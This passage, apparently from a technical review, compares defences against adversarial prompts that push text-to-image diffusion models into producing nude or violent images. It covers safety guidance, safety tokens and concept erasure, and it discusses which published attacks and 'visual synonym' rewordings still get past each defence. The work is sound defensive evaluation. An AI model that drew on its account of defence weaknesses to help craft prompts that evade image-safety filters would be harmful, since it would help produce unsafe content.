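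Raising SLD's strength from strong to max didn't reduce unsafe political content. The unsafe ratio rose from 35.67% to 37.33% in Yuan and colleagues' test and from 24.88% to 25.87% in Jing and colleagues'. More strength helps only if SLD steers away from the content being tested, and its list of unsafe subjects may not cover what these tests count as political, such as politicians and ballot boxes.

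The wording of the unsafe text can matter more than the level. With Jain and colleagues' ordinary negative prompt, which listed eight terms for nudity, attack success was 17.89% on the 77-token set and FID was 18.33, both better than at the max level. With Yu and Moon's simple negative prompt, 72.70% of images on Ring-A-Bell were unsafe. Their negative prompt was probably less specific because their evaluation covers many kinds of unsafe content, but the two studies also used different detectors, which may explain part of the gap.

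### The scale of a negative prompt

With standard negative prompting, raising *s* can also strengthen an attack. Jain and colleagues tested this by raising it from 7.5 to 20. Attack success rose from 17.89% to 57.89% on one Ring-A-Bell set, from 28.42% to 49.47% on another and from 34.74% to 42.11% on the third. FID also worsened, from 18.33 to 25.33. (The labels for the 16-token and 77-token sets don't match those in the paper's main results, but attacks became more successful whichever labels are right.)

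A separate scale for the negative prompt avoids this problem. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, start from the rule

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)-s_n(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $s_n$ is the negative scale. When $s_n=s$, this is the anchored rule that Jain and colleagues use, and a larger $s_n$ strengthens the safety term without touching the user's. If a prompt's unsafe content is 1.2 times that of the negative prompt, guidance at $s=7.5$ turns it into 9 units, and any $s_n$ above 9 more than cancels it.

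Chang and colleagues compared a fixed negative prompt with one that a vision-language model rewrites during sampling. At 10 of the 50 denoising steps, their system estimates the finished image from the current latent. The vision-language model names anything unsafe in this blurry estimate, and those words become the negative prompt for the following steps. The table gives attack success in percent on three sets of adversarial prompts.

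| Negative prompt | $s_n$ | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.7 | 0.312 | – |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 0.313 | 107.3 |
| Fixed | 15 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.296 | 136.1 |
| Fixed | 20 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.277 | 152.5 |
| Rewritten | 7.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 0.312 | 8.0 |
| Rewritten | 15 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 9.9 | 0.311 | 12.9 |
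| Rewritten | 20 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 0.311 | 15.3 |
| Rewritten | 25 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.311 | 15.1 |

Raising $s_n$ greatly reduced attack success with both kinds of prompt. On Ring-A-Bell, attack success rose by a few images at the top of each range. The detector's average nudity score kept falling in both cases, so attack success has probably levelled off rather than started to rise.

At higher strength, the fixed prompt lowered the CLIP score of harmless images, while the rewritten one hardly affected it, presumably because the vision-language model usually found nothing to remove. The FID figures are harder to interpret because they rest on only 100 images, very few for this measure. Values as low as 8 would also be surprising in a comparison with real photographs, and the value for the unprotected model is missing, which suggests that its own images served as the reference. If so,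 FID here measures how much the safeguard changed the pictures, not whether it made them worse.

In Chang and colleagues' tests on P4D and UnlearnDiff, the fixed prompt at a scale of 15 or 20 blocked more attacks than the rewritten prompt did at any scale. These results don't support their claim that for every setting of the fixed prompt, some setting of the rewritten one is better on both safety and CLIP score. The rewritten prompt is also slower, at 29.7 seconds per image compared with 12.0 for the fixed prompt and 8.0 for no negative prompt.

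### The guidance scale with a safety token in place

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues appear to have tested how raising *s* affects a safety token. This would be useful to know, particularly as many Stable Diffusion interfaces let the user set *s*. Both groups vary λ, and Yuan and colleagues also vary the number of training steps, but these settings change the token itself and not the guidance that multiplies it.

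Jain and colleagues' result at *s* = 20 is the closest evidence, because *s* scales the effect of a safety token along with that of the user's words, as it does with a standard negative prompt. The result suggests that a higher *s* could help adversarial prompts get past a token. But the effect could differ in size or even direction, because a token changes the prompted prediction directly, while a negative prompt serves as a reference to steer away from. A proper test would keep the token fixed and vary *s* from about 1 to 20, on plainly worded unsafe prompts as well as adversarial ones.

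### When the push matters

The effect of strength also depends on timing, because the main shapes of an image form in the first few denoising steps. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) compared successful and failed attempts to remove an object with a negative prompt. In the successes, the negative prompt's attention reached the object's location early. In one failure it arrived only at step 8, when the object was almost complete, and the negative prompt changed little more than fine details. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) reports that the same study found successive noise predictions to be highly correlated, so an image tends to continue in the direction it has taken. The study also found, according to the 2025 paper, that a negative prompt can produce the thing it names if it steers towards that thing more strongly than the user's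 prompt does.

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, give a mathematical argument for pushing early. Their method steers the latent away from a set of unsafe example images. Let $h$ be the safety margin of the image in progress, positive when it is safe and negative when it is unsafe, and let $\tau$ be time, running from noise to finished image. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, their assumptions imply

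$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}\ \ge\ -L\,|h|+\mu\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the safety push, $\mu$ is a lower bound on how directly it points towards safety, and $L$ limits how fast the model's own denoising can change the margin. For an unsafe image, the worst case is that denoising carries it further into the unsafe region, at a rate that grows with the distance. An early push then counts for more because it prevents some of this growth. Its weight at a deadline $\tau_c$ is

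$$\exp\left(\int_\tau^{\tau_c}L\,du\right)$$

If $L$ is 3 and the deadline is halfway through sampling, a push at the start has a weight of about 4.5, and the same push at $\tau=0.4$ has a weight of 1.35. Kim and colleagues switch the push off after the deadline because they assume a safe image will stay safe while the model fills in details.

The argument works better for moving an image out of the unsafe region than for keeping it out. On the safe side of the boundary, the same inequality allows denoising to pull the image back, so the gains from early pushes can shrink and a later push may have more effect. Kim and colleagues apply the growing weight on both sides. In their two-dimensional example, stopping early brought the samples closer to the desired distribution than pushing throughout (a squared distance of 0.937 versus 1.009).

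In practice, such windows are short. Safe Denoiser, an earlier method that also uses unsafe example images, acts only in the first 22% of the process, and Safety-Guided Flow originally acted in the first 20%. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that a 20% window contains no steps on a model that generates an image in four steps. In that paper's tests, the push had a real effect only when applied throughout the process.

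Timing may also explain part of the difference between SLD's levels, because higher levels start earlier. The medium level starts after ten steps. If an unsafe figure is nearly complete by about step 8, that is too late to change much, whatever the level's other settings. No published preset changes only the start, so it's hard to say how much of the max level's advantage comes from starting early and how much from stronger guidance.

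*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses the partly generated image to set the strength of the correction and when to release it. Adding this method to SAFREE cut attack success from 60.1% to 16.7% on MMA-Diffusion, another set of adversarial prompts. Replacing the part that controls strength and release with SAFREE's default behaviour raised attack success to 49.2%, the largest increase from removing any of the method's five parts. Because that part controls both strength and timing, the result doesn't show which matters more.

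### The price of the last few points

The first increase in strength usually improves safety more, relative to the loss in CLIP score, than later increases do. In PromptSafe's sweep, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of unsafe images by 51.5 percentage points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.37 points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share by 5 more points and lowered the score by 3.89. Chang and colleagues' fixed negative prompt follows the same pattern on P4D. Raising its scale from 7.5 to 15 cut attack success by 24.5 points, and raising it from 15 to 20 cut it by only 5.3, although the two increases lowered the CLIP score by similar amounts.

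How much SLD gains from a higher safety level depends on who writes the prompts. On I2P, whose prompts come from real users, Yu and Moon's figures improve by 5.7 points from no safeguard to the weak level but by only 1.6 from strong to max. On Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts, the same two steps bring improvements of 3.8 and 18.9 points. A provider worried mainly about ordinary users therefore has little reason to choose max, while one expecting attacks gets most of the benefit from max, the level that damages images most.

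Much of the damage to harmless images comes from applying the same strength to harmless prompts as to malicious ones. PromptSafe's gate gives harmless prompts an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.99 for malicious ones, so they get very little of the token. This fits the large drop in CLIP score when Jing and colleagues removed the gate. Yu and Moon's own method, SP-Guard, uses the first ten steps to measure how closely the prompt's direction matches that of the unsafe concepts. It then sets the strength of the push accordingly and applies it only to the parts of the latent that those concepts affect most. On Ring-A-Bell it produced fewer unsafe images than SLD's max level, 25.45% against 33.83%, with a much better FID of 20.78 against 33.85. But on MMA-Diffusion it produced more, 48.58% against 41.92%. Adjusting the strength in this way spares harmless images, but the safeguard can be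 too weak when it underestimates how unsafe an adversarial prompt is.

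## Results on fixed sets of adversarial prompts

Most papers that propose a safeguard evaluate it on adversarial prompts that other researchers have published. Using the same prompts for every safeguard allows a direct comparison of safety tokens, negative prompts and erased models. If a published prompt gets through, an attacker could have used it with no extra work. But nobody has adapted these prompts to the safeguard under test, so a prompt written for that safeguard might succeed even if the published ones fail.

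### The prompt sets

Five prompt sets appear in most of these comparisons. Ring-A-Bell generates its prompts without access to any image model's internals, so they target no particular safeguard. MMA-Diffusion's prompts avoid explicit words to get past prompt filters. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) targets two safeguards, ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). UnlearnDiffAtk targets models that have undergone concept erasure, and SneakyPrompt targets safety filters such as the one on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. P4D is therefore the only one of the five that targets safety conditioning, and none targets a safety token.

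Papers often use different sets of prompts under the same name. The table compares three papers, including *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind AdvUnlearn), which re-tested four older safeguards. The team's own method adds words to a prompt whose first image was unsafe. It works on top of any of the four safeguards, so they had no obvious reason to favour one.

| Prompt set | Jain and colleagues | *Decoupled Safety Control* | Zhang and colleagues |
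|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 95 at each of three lengths | 79 | 95 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 812 |
| P4D | 151 | – | 451 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 116 | 81 |

The prompt sets differ in strength as well as size. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safeguard produced nudity for 98.7% of the P4D prompts used by Jain and colleagues, but for only 34.1% of those used by Zhang and colleagues. Jain and colleagues explain that some earlier papers used substitute versions of Ring-A-Bell and P4D because the originals weren't yet public. *Decoupled Safety Control* takes its prompts from the code of those earlier papers. One of the Ring-A-Bell prompts it prints is a fluent sentence that mentions nudity outright, whereas many prompts in the original sets are mostly seemingly random fragments.

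The UnlearnDiffAtk prompts printed in the same paper read like ordinary requests for a picture, so the released file may contain the attack's starting prompts rather than its finished ones. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' SneakyPrompt set consists of 181 requests that GPT-4 wrote, apparently not yet altered by any attack.

### PromptGuard's comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested PromptGuard on MMA-Diffusion and on two versions of SneakyPrompt, one using natural words and one using invented words. The table gives the unsafe ratio, in percent, for some of the safeguards they compared.

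| Safeguard | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.91 | 52.26 | 46.23 | 60.47 |
| SLD, max level | 55.78 | 23.62 | 15.58 | 31.66 |
| Image checker | 24.12 | 20.10 | 20.10 | 21.44 |
| SafeGen | 6.53 | 15.08 | 13.57 | 11.73 |
| UCE | 11.06 | 3.02 | 4.02 | 6.03 |
| PromptGuard | 5.53 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 2.35 |

The figures for individual sets are all multiples of 1/199, so each set probably had 199 images. PromptGuard's average would then correspond to 14 unsafe images out of 597, compared with 36 for UCE, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance. PromptGuard's lead over SafeGen, which retrains the denoiser's self-attention layers to erase unsafe content, is much less certain on MMA-Diffusion, where PromptGuard produced 11 unsafe images and SafeGen produced 13.

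These prompts probably weren't optimised with the safety token in place. The MMA-Diffusion prompts can't have been, because they came from a public dataset. For SneakyPrompt, Yuan and colleagues write that they "reproduce" the attack, but they don't specify which system they ran it against. If they had run it separately against each safeguard, it should have done best against the model with no safeguard. But it produced unsafe images from that model about half the time, less often than the 71.17% they measured for plainly worded sexual prompts. More likely, they made the prompts once, to get past a filter, and then reused them for every safeguard. Rewording a prompt to pass a filter can weaken its meaning, which would also make the prompt less effective against a token.

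The SneakyPrompt results are therefore weak evidence that PromptGuard resists attacks. MMA-Diffusion is a harder test, because its prompts were more effective than plain ones on the unprotected model. PromptGuard's unsafe ratio rose from 1.50% on plain sexual prompts to 5.53% on MMA-Diffusion's, so the adversarial wording helped the attack, but not by much. This is a good result for a token that can't change the encoded vectors of the user's words.

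### TraSCE's comparison for nudity

Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with more erasure methods than Yuan and colleagues tested. One of these, RECE, edits cross-attention as UCE does, but extends the edit to text vectors that still bring back the erased concept. The table gives attack success in percent, with a range across Ring-A-Bell's three prompt lengths. It also gives image quality on harmless COCO captions.

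| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3–93.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.71 | 0.304 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.77 | 0.286 |
| ESD | 20.0–35.8 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 9.5–12.6 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 17.99 | 0.302 |
| RECE | 4.2–5.3 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 5.6 | 17.74 | 0.302 |
| SLD, max level | 23.2–42.1 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 9.2 | 28.75 | 0.284 |
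| SAFREE | 35.8–55.8 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 19.32 | 0.301 |
| Standard negative prompt | 17.9–34.7 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.33 | 0.301 |
| TraSCE | 1.1–2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 17.41 | 0.299 |

AdvUnlearn blocked every prompt in all four sets. This result is more convincing because it comes from Jain and colleagues, who had a competing method of their own. But AdvUnlearn's CLIP score was almost as low as that of SLD's max level, although its FID was much better. The only other method to block everything, Unlearn-Saliency, did far more damage, with an FID of 44.20 and a CLIP score of 0.262.

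Among the methods that do not change the model's weights, TraSCE did best on every set. Most of its improvement on Ring-A-Bell came from anchoring the guidance at the empty prompt. Anchoring alone reduced attack success to between 4.2% and 11.6%, and adding the steering step reduced it further, to between 1.1% and 2.1%. This supports Jain and colleagues' account of guidance collapse.

TraSCE was less successful on MMA-Diffusion, where one prompt in six still bypassed it and both ESD and RECE did slightly better. Jain and colleagues measured the alignment gap only on Ring-A-Bell's prompts. MMA-Diffusion's prompts may produce larger gaps, which would weaken the steering step and cause anchoring to leave more of the request in place.

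The ranking of the other safeguards depends heavily on the prompt set. Concept Ablation, an erasure method that trains a model to treat the unwanted concept like a broader one, let through 86% to 92% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 9.9% of MMA-Diffusion's. P4D's prompts were written to attack ESD and SLD, yet only 9.3% of them succeeded against ESD, fewer than against UCE or SAFREE. Prompts written for one copy of an erased model may be much less effective against another copy, or when generation starts from different noise.

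Comparing the columns also requires some caution. Jain and colleagues copied the Ring-A-Bell figures for ESD and standard negative prompting from an earlier paper, as they did for SLD, though they re-ran negative prompting as a check. For Ring-A-Bell, they used an older version of NudeNet and counted only genitals, the anus and female breasts. For the other three sets, they also counted buttocks and bare male chests.

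Negative prompting reduced image quality only slightly on COCO, but this may not hold for other prompts. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues suppressed one of ten kinds of object at a time, such as golf balls or churches, and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still generate the other nine. The classifier recognised those objects in 78.2% of images from the unprotected model, but in only 56.9% with standard negative prompting and 55.8% with TraSCE. UCE, which has an explicit list of concepts to preserve, scored 79.8%. ESD scored 63.2%, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee better preservation.

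### Violence reverses the order

In the same paper, Jain and colleagues found erasure much less effective for violence. They used 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts and a classifier called Q16, which labels images as unsafe if they contain violence or blood.

| Safeguard | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6 |
| Standard negative prompt | 94.8 |
| UCE | 89.8 |
| RECE | 89.2 |
| ESD | 86.0 |
| SLD, strong level | 80.4 |
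| TraSCE | 50.0 |
| SLD, max level | 40.4 |

Violence is harder than nudity to describe in a few words. It includes weapons, wounds, fights and fires, and erasing one phrase may leave many of these intact. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images. Of the existing methods they tested, DUO was the strongest on nudity but did less well on violence. They also attributed this to the variety of violent content.

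This explanation applies to negative prompts too. Jain and colleagues' negative prompt was only "violence, blood", and with the standard rule it blocked almost nothing. TraSCE used the same two words and blocked half the attacks, so how guidance uses the text can matter as much as the text. SLD's max level did best but greatly reduced image quality. Some of its success could come from altering images so much that Q16 no longer recognises the violence. Jain and colleagues treat the violence figures as only indicative.

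The reversal may not apply to prompts without an attack. On violent prompts of this kind, Yuan and colleagues measured nearly equal unsafe ratios, 8.17% for UCE and 9.67% for SLD's max level. Zhang and colleagues did find a reversal on I2P's violence prompts, which came from real users. Q16 flagged 14.6% of images with SLD's max level, compared with 39.0% for ESD and 40.1% for RECE. However, the erased models in that test may have been trained to remove only nudity, which would make the comparison unfair.

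AdvUnlearn is missing from the violence comparison, so its perfect result on nudity doesn't show that it would block violence. Its training searches for attacks near a named concept, and violence is so broad that more wordings may fall outside the area it searches.

### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control*, published in October 2026, reports the strongest recent result for safety conditioning. Its method, DSC, runs on top of SLD or SAFREE.

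With SAFREE, DSC uses three predictions, for the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$), the prompt after SAFREE has filtered it ($\epsilon_f$) and the empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). It calculates two differences:

$$d^-=\epsilon_p-\epsilon_f,\qquad d^+=\epsilon_f-\epsilon_\varnothing$$

DSC treats the part of the request that the filter removed as evidence of unsafe content, and it tries to preserve what the filtered prompt still asks for. When the two overlap, removing the unsafe content also damages the content DSC is trying to preserve.

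At each step, DSC can apply a full correction, a softened correction or none. If $v$ is the full correction and $h$ is the direction to preserve, the softened version is

$$u=v-\gamma\,\frac{\langle v,h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

The fraction measures how much of $v$ points along $h$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. At $\gamma=1$, the correction does not affect the preserved direction. DSC rejects corrections that overlap too much with the harmless content, then picks the one that best matches the unsafe evidence from those that remain. If none qualifies, it leaves SAFREE's step unchanged.

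DSC's correction can stay at full strength for the first 72% of the denoising steps and then fades. SAFREE on its own uses its filtered text for at most about nine steps, so DSC can act for much longer. This could explain a good part of the improvement in the next table, which gives attack success in percent.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
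| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 42.2 | 62.8 | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7 | 28.4 | 65.1 | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

The improvement on MMA-Diffusion is well supported. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images from SAFREE with DSC is 14.5% to 19.0%. Five doctoral students also labelled all 1,000 images from each of four set-ups without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 13.1% of the images from SAFREE with DSC to be unsafe, compared with 47.9% from SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, the earlier method that steers away from unsafe example images. Two other automatic judges, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, rated about 7% of the images from SAFREE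 with DSC unsafe. The measured rate therefore varies more than twofold between judges, but DSC did better under every judge.

On these figures, DSC beats the erasure methods in the table by a wide margin. But the comparison doesn't include AdvUnlearn, which, unlike ESD and RECE, trains against prompts that an attacker has optimised. The students also didn't label any images from the erased models.

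### Why RECE scores 13% in one paper and 65% in another

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, RECE let through 13.3% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts in Jain and colleagues' test and 65.1% in *Decoupled Safety Control*. The next table lists four papers' results on this prompt set.

| Safeguard | Jain and colleagues | *Decoupled Safety Control* | Zhang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 96.2 | 76.7 | 82.9 |
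| ESD | 12.7 | 62.8 | 6.2 | – |
| RECE | 13.3 | 65.1 | 32.0 | – |
| UCE | 17.7 | – | – | 11.1 |
| SAFREE | 36.4 | 60.1 | 33.6 | – |
| SLD, max level | 52.1 | 88.1 (level not given) | 52.5 | 55.8 |

The detection threshold can't by itself explain the gap between the two papers' results. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if NudeNet's score for the image passed 0.45, while *Decoupled Safety Control* required 0.6. A higher threshold should flag fewer images, yet *Decoupled Safety Control* reports far more successful attacks. The number of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since both papers used 1,000 and got nearly the same result with no safeguard.

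The detectors may still differ in other ways. Jain and colleagues looked for individual body parts, whereas *Decoupled Safety Control* describes a single "nude class probability" for the image. Two detectors could agree on the unprotected model's images, nearly all of which are explicit, but disagree on the partly clothed figures that an erased model might produce. However, the students' labels suggest that the detector in *Decoupled Safety Control* wasn't simply too sensitive. The students judged 47.9% of the images from SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow unsafe, while NudeNet flagged 42.3%.

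The papers also differ on how much RECE harms image quality, which is measured without a nudity detector. RECE raised FID over the unprotected model by about 1 point in Jain and colleagues' test and by almost 9 points in *Decoupled Safety Control*, while Na and colleagues found practically no change. A difference in detectors can't explain why RECE did more damage to harmless images in the paper where it also gave less protection. It seems more likely that the papers used different RECE weights or generated images from them in different ways.

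The history of the code fits this explanation. Jain and colleagues followed the evaluation code released with RECE, where RECE's settings were presumably right. *Decoupled Safety Control* followed the code of Safety-Guided Flow and Safe Denoiser. For ESD, a gap of this size could also come from using different versions of the method. Both papers label their nudity results "ESD" without specifying whether they used ESD-u, the version meant for nudity, or ESD-x.

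Zhang and colleagues' figure of 32.0% for RECE is harder to explain. They removed duplicate prompts, leaving 812, and fewer of these succeeded on the unprotected model. That should have lowered the figure for RECE as well. Yet their RECE figure is more than twice Jain and colleagues', while their ESD figure is only half as high. A change of prompts or detector would probably have moved both figures in the same direction, so this also suggests that the erased models differed.

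### Which rankings hold across papers

Jain and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* all tested two older erasure methods, ESD and RECE, and two older kinds of safety conditioning, SLD and SAFREE. They used four prompt sets, except that one paper left out P4D, which gives eleven comparisons for nudity. Either ESD or RECE had the lowest attack success rate in ten of them. The exception was MMA-Diffusion in *Decoupled Safety Control*, where SAFREE had a lower rate than ESD by less than three points. The better of the two erasure methods therefore usually resists fixed nudity prompts better than either kind of safety conditioning, though the size of the advantage varies greatly.

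Whether RECE or ESD erases better depends on the prompt set, but the papers agree on the ranking for each set. RECE did better on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk every time, and ESD did better on MMA-Diffusion and P4D every time, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that editing weights removes the targeted concept but leaves other routes to unsafe images, which MMA-Diffusion exposes. Their explanation fits RECE's 32.0% in their test but not ESD's 6.2%. The difference may instead arise because RECE's edit, like UCE's, can miss a prompt whose text vectors are different enough, while ESD-u depends less on the wording.

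Results are much less consistent on whether SLD or SAFREE works better. SAFREE did better on MMA-Diffusion in all three papers that compared them, but the four papers with Ring-A-Bell results are evenly split. In Na and colleagues' test, 24% of Ring-A-Bell's attacks succeeded against SLD and 64% against SAFREE, and Jain and colleagues' figures also favour SLD. The other two papers found the opposite. SLD's level could explain some of this, since it makes a large difference and not every paper states it. But it can't explain why the max level let through 72.6% of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test and at most 42.1% in the figures that Jain and colleagues copied. SAFREE's performance is also uncertain, because Jain and colleagues couldn't reproduce all the results in its original paper and reported their own instead.

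SLD's weakness against MMA-Diffusion is one of the most consistent findings. Three papers report attack success rates of 52.1%, 52.5% and 55.8% against SLD's strongest setting (Max), despite using different subsets of the prompts and two kinds of detector. Published prompts can therefore override this form of safety conditioning about half the time.

The newer methods have had less outside testing. PromptGuard, TraSCE and DSC each did best among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged in the paper that introduced it, but none of these papers tests either of the other two methods. PromptGuard and TraSCE can be roughly compared on MMA-Diffusion, because their papers report fairly similar unsafe rates for SLD's max level and UCE. PromptGuard let through 5.5% of the prompts and TraSCE 16.6%, which suggests that a safety token can work at least as well as a carefully designed negative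 prompt. But UCE's rate was 6.6 points lower in PromptGuard's paper than in TraSCE's, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in the detector or the choice of prompts.

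## Tests by informed attackers and probes of erased models

A safeguard that blocks published adversarial prompts can do much worse against prompts written for it. When Jain and colleagues tested ESD with fixed prompts from P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, 9.3% and 15.5% succeeded. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 75% and 80% for the same two attacks, which normally search for prompts against the erased model itself. The paper also uses a broader definition of nudity, but this explains little of the gap, because only 14% of ordinary prompts succeeded against ESD in its test.

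A score on fixed prompts is therefore closer to a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, and an adaptive attack gives a better estimate.

### Adaptive tests of input-side safeguards

Jing and colleagues ran two tests of PromptSafe that they call adaptive. In one, they disturbed the denoiser's predictions while training the safety token, and the unsafe ratio rose from 6.25% to 9.13%. In the other, they altered the text vector that the gate uses to classify prompts. The gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and the unsafe ratio rose to 11.00%. The gate's average score for harmless prompts also rose, from 0.07 to 0.34, so PromptSafe applied more of the token to them, and the CLIP score for harmless images fell from 26.10 to 24.59.

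Neither test searched over user prompts against the finished defence. Disturbing the training requires access that an ordinary user doesn't have. Altering the gate's input is closer to what a user might attempt, but a user can only send words, and there may be no words that produce the altered vector. That attack also aimed only to mislead the gate. An attacker who searched directly for unsafe images might do better, so 11.00% isn't an upper limit.

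The result suggests that a weakened token still helps. The gate misjudged about three in ten malicious prompts, yet the unsafe ratio rose by less than five percentage points, partly because many of these prompts may produce nothing unsafe even without a safeguard. This also limits what Jing and colleagues' test with two published jailbreak methods can show. PromptSafe reduced the unsafe ratios to 1.25% and 0.42%, but the unprotected model's ratios were only 13.75% and 8.40%.

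Qi and colleagues came closer to the right kind of test when they evaluated SafeGuider, which classifies prompts by their end-of-text vector. They modified a published attack to try to keep a prompt's harmful meaning while getting past the classifier. The highest success rate was 1.84%, where success meant both getting past SafeGuider and producing an unsafe image. They explain that the two goals conflict because the classifier detects harmful meaning. This explanation assumes that an unsafe image requires an unsafe meaning in the text vectors.

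Independent adaptive tests of PromptGuard are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues tested it with existing attacks and interpret the low unsafe ratios as evidence that the token has learned "robust, high-level safety representations". The results support the weaker claim that the token works on kinds of wording absent from its training. Given the difference between ESD's two sets of results, an attacker who searched for prompts with the token in place could succeed much more often than the 5.53% measured on MMA-Diffusion's fixed prompts.

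### Visual synonyms

Some innocuous words describe things that look like unsafe content, such as spilled red paint, which can look like blood. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call prompts that exploit this "visual synonym attacks". (Their paper and its method, both named *AEGIS*, are unrelated to Li and colleagues' *AEGIS*.) The text encoder represents a prompt about red paint much like a harmless one about blue paint, but the finished image resembles an unsafe image. Because the attack uses ordinary language and needs no access to the model, it directly tests whether a prompt can override a safeguard.

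Huang and colleagues compared their method with 16 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success in percent for some of them. Receler, an erasure method, adds small trainable modules to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | Visual synonyms, nudity | Visual synonyms, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 98 | 65 |
| SLD, strong level | 82 | 55 | 5 |
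| SAFREE | 77 | 44 | 8 |
| SafeGuider | 22 | 37 | 11 |
| ESD | 96 | 80 | 30 |
| UCE | 68 | 30 | 15 |
| Receler | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1 | 17 | 23 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 3 | 0 |

SafeGuider let through 37% of the nudity prompts, about twenty times the highest rate in its own adaptive test. The two tests differed in their prompts and measures, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a prompt must have an unsafe text vector to produce an unsafe image. AdvUnlearn blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's optimised prompts but let through 17% of the visual synonyms for nudity, probably because its training covers wordings close to the name of the erased concept.

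SLD and SAFREE did better than every erasure method in the table on violence, but worse than UCE, Receler and AdvUnlearn on nudity. ESD's figures need more caution because the copy tested may have erased nudity poorly. It let through slightly more of Ring-A-Bell's prompts than the unprotected model did, whereas earlier tests put ESD's rate at 20% to 46%.

AEGIS responds to what is forming in the image. Huang and colleagues compared the denoiser's internal activity for visual synonyms with its activity for an openly unsafe "anchor" prompt. Early in generation, the visual synonyms behaved like harmless prompts, but in the middle steps they moved towards the anchor. Most of this change involved about 10% of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. AEGIS adjusts the output $v$ of each of these heads while leaving the model's weights unchanged:

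$$v^{\mathrm{new}}=v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\hat a,\qquad \omega=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the head's output for the anchor prompt, $\hat a$ is $a$ scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The push is zero when the head's output doesn't resemble the anchor's and reaches full strength once their similarity passes $\beta$. A harmless prompt about ketchup should therefore get a much weaker push than one that is producing a bloody scene.

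AEGIS had an advantage in this comparison because Huang and colleagues used visual synonyms to choose the heads. When they added visual synonyms to the training of ESD and AdvUnlearn, attack success rates for nudity fell to zero with both methods. For violence, they fell to zero with ESD and 7% with AdvUnlearn. Huang and colleagues argue that this extra training damages other content, and ESD's CLIP score did fall from 30.58 to 29.56. But the nudity version of AdvUnlearn improved on both CLIP score and FID. Much of the two methods' weakness therefore seems to come from what their training covers. A provider can add known visual synonyms to the training but can't list every one users might think of.

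They also tested AEGIS against an attacker who knows which heads it adjusts. The attack altered the end of a prompt to reduce the activity that triggers AEGIS while keeping the prompt close to its original meaning. It reduced that activity, but almost none of the resulting images were unsafe. This is encouraging, though the attack did not directly optimise for unsafe images, and the more weight it gave to avoiding the trigger, the further the prompt drifted from its original meaning. An attack that scored candidate prompts by the images they produced would be a stronger test.

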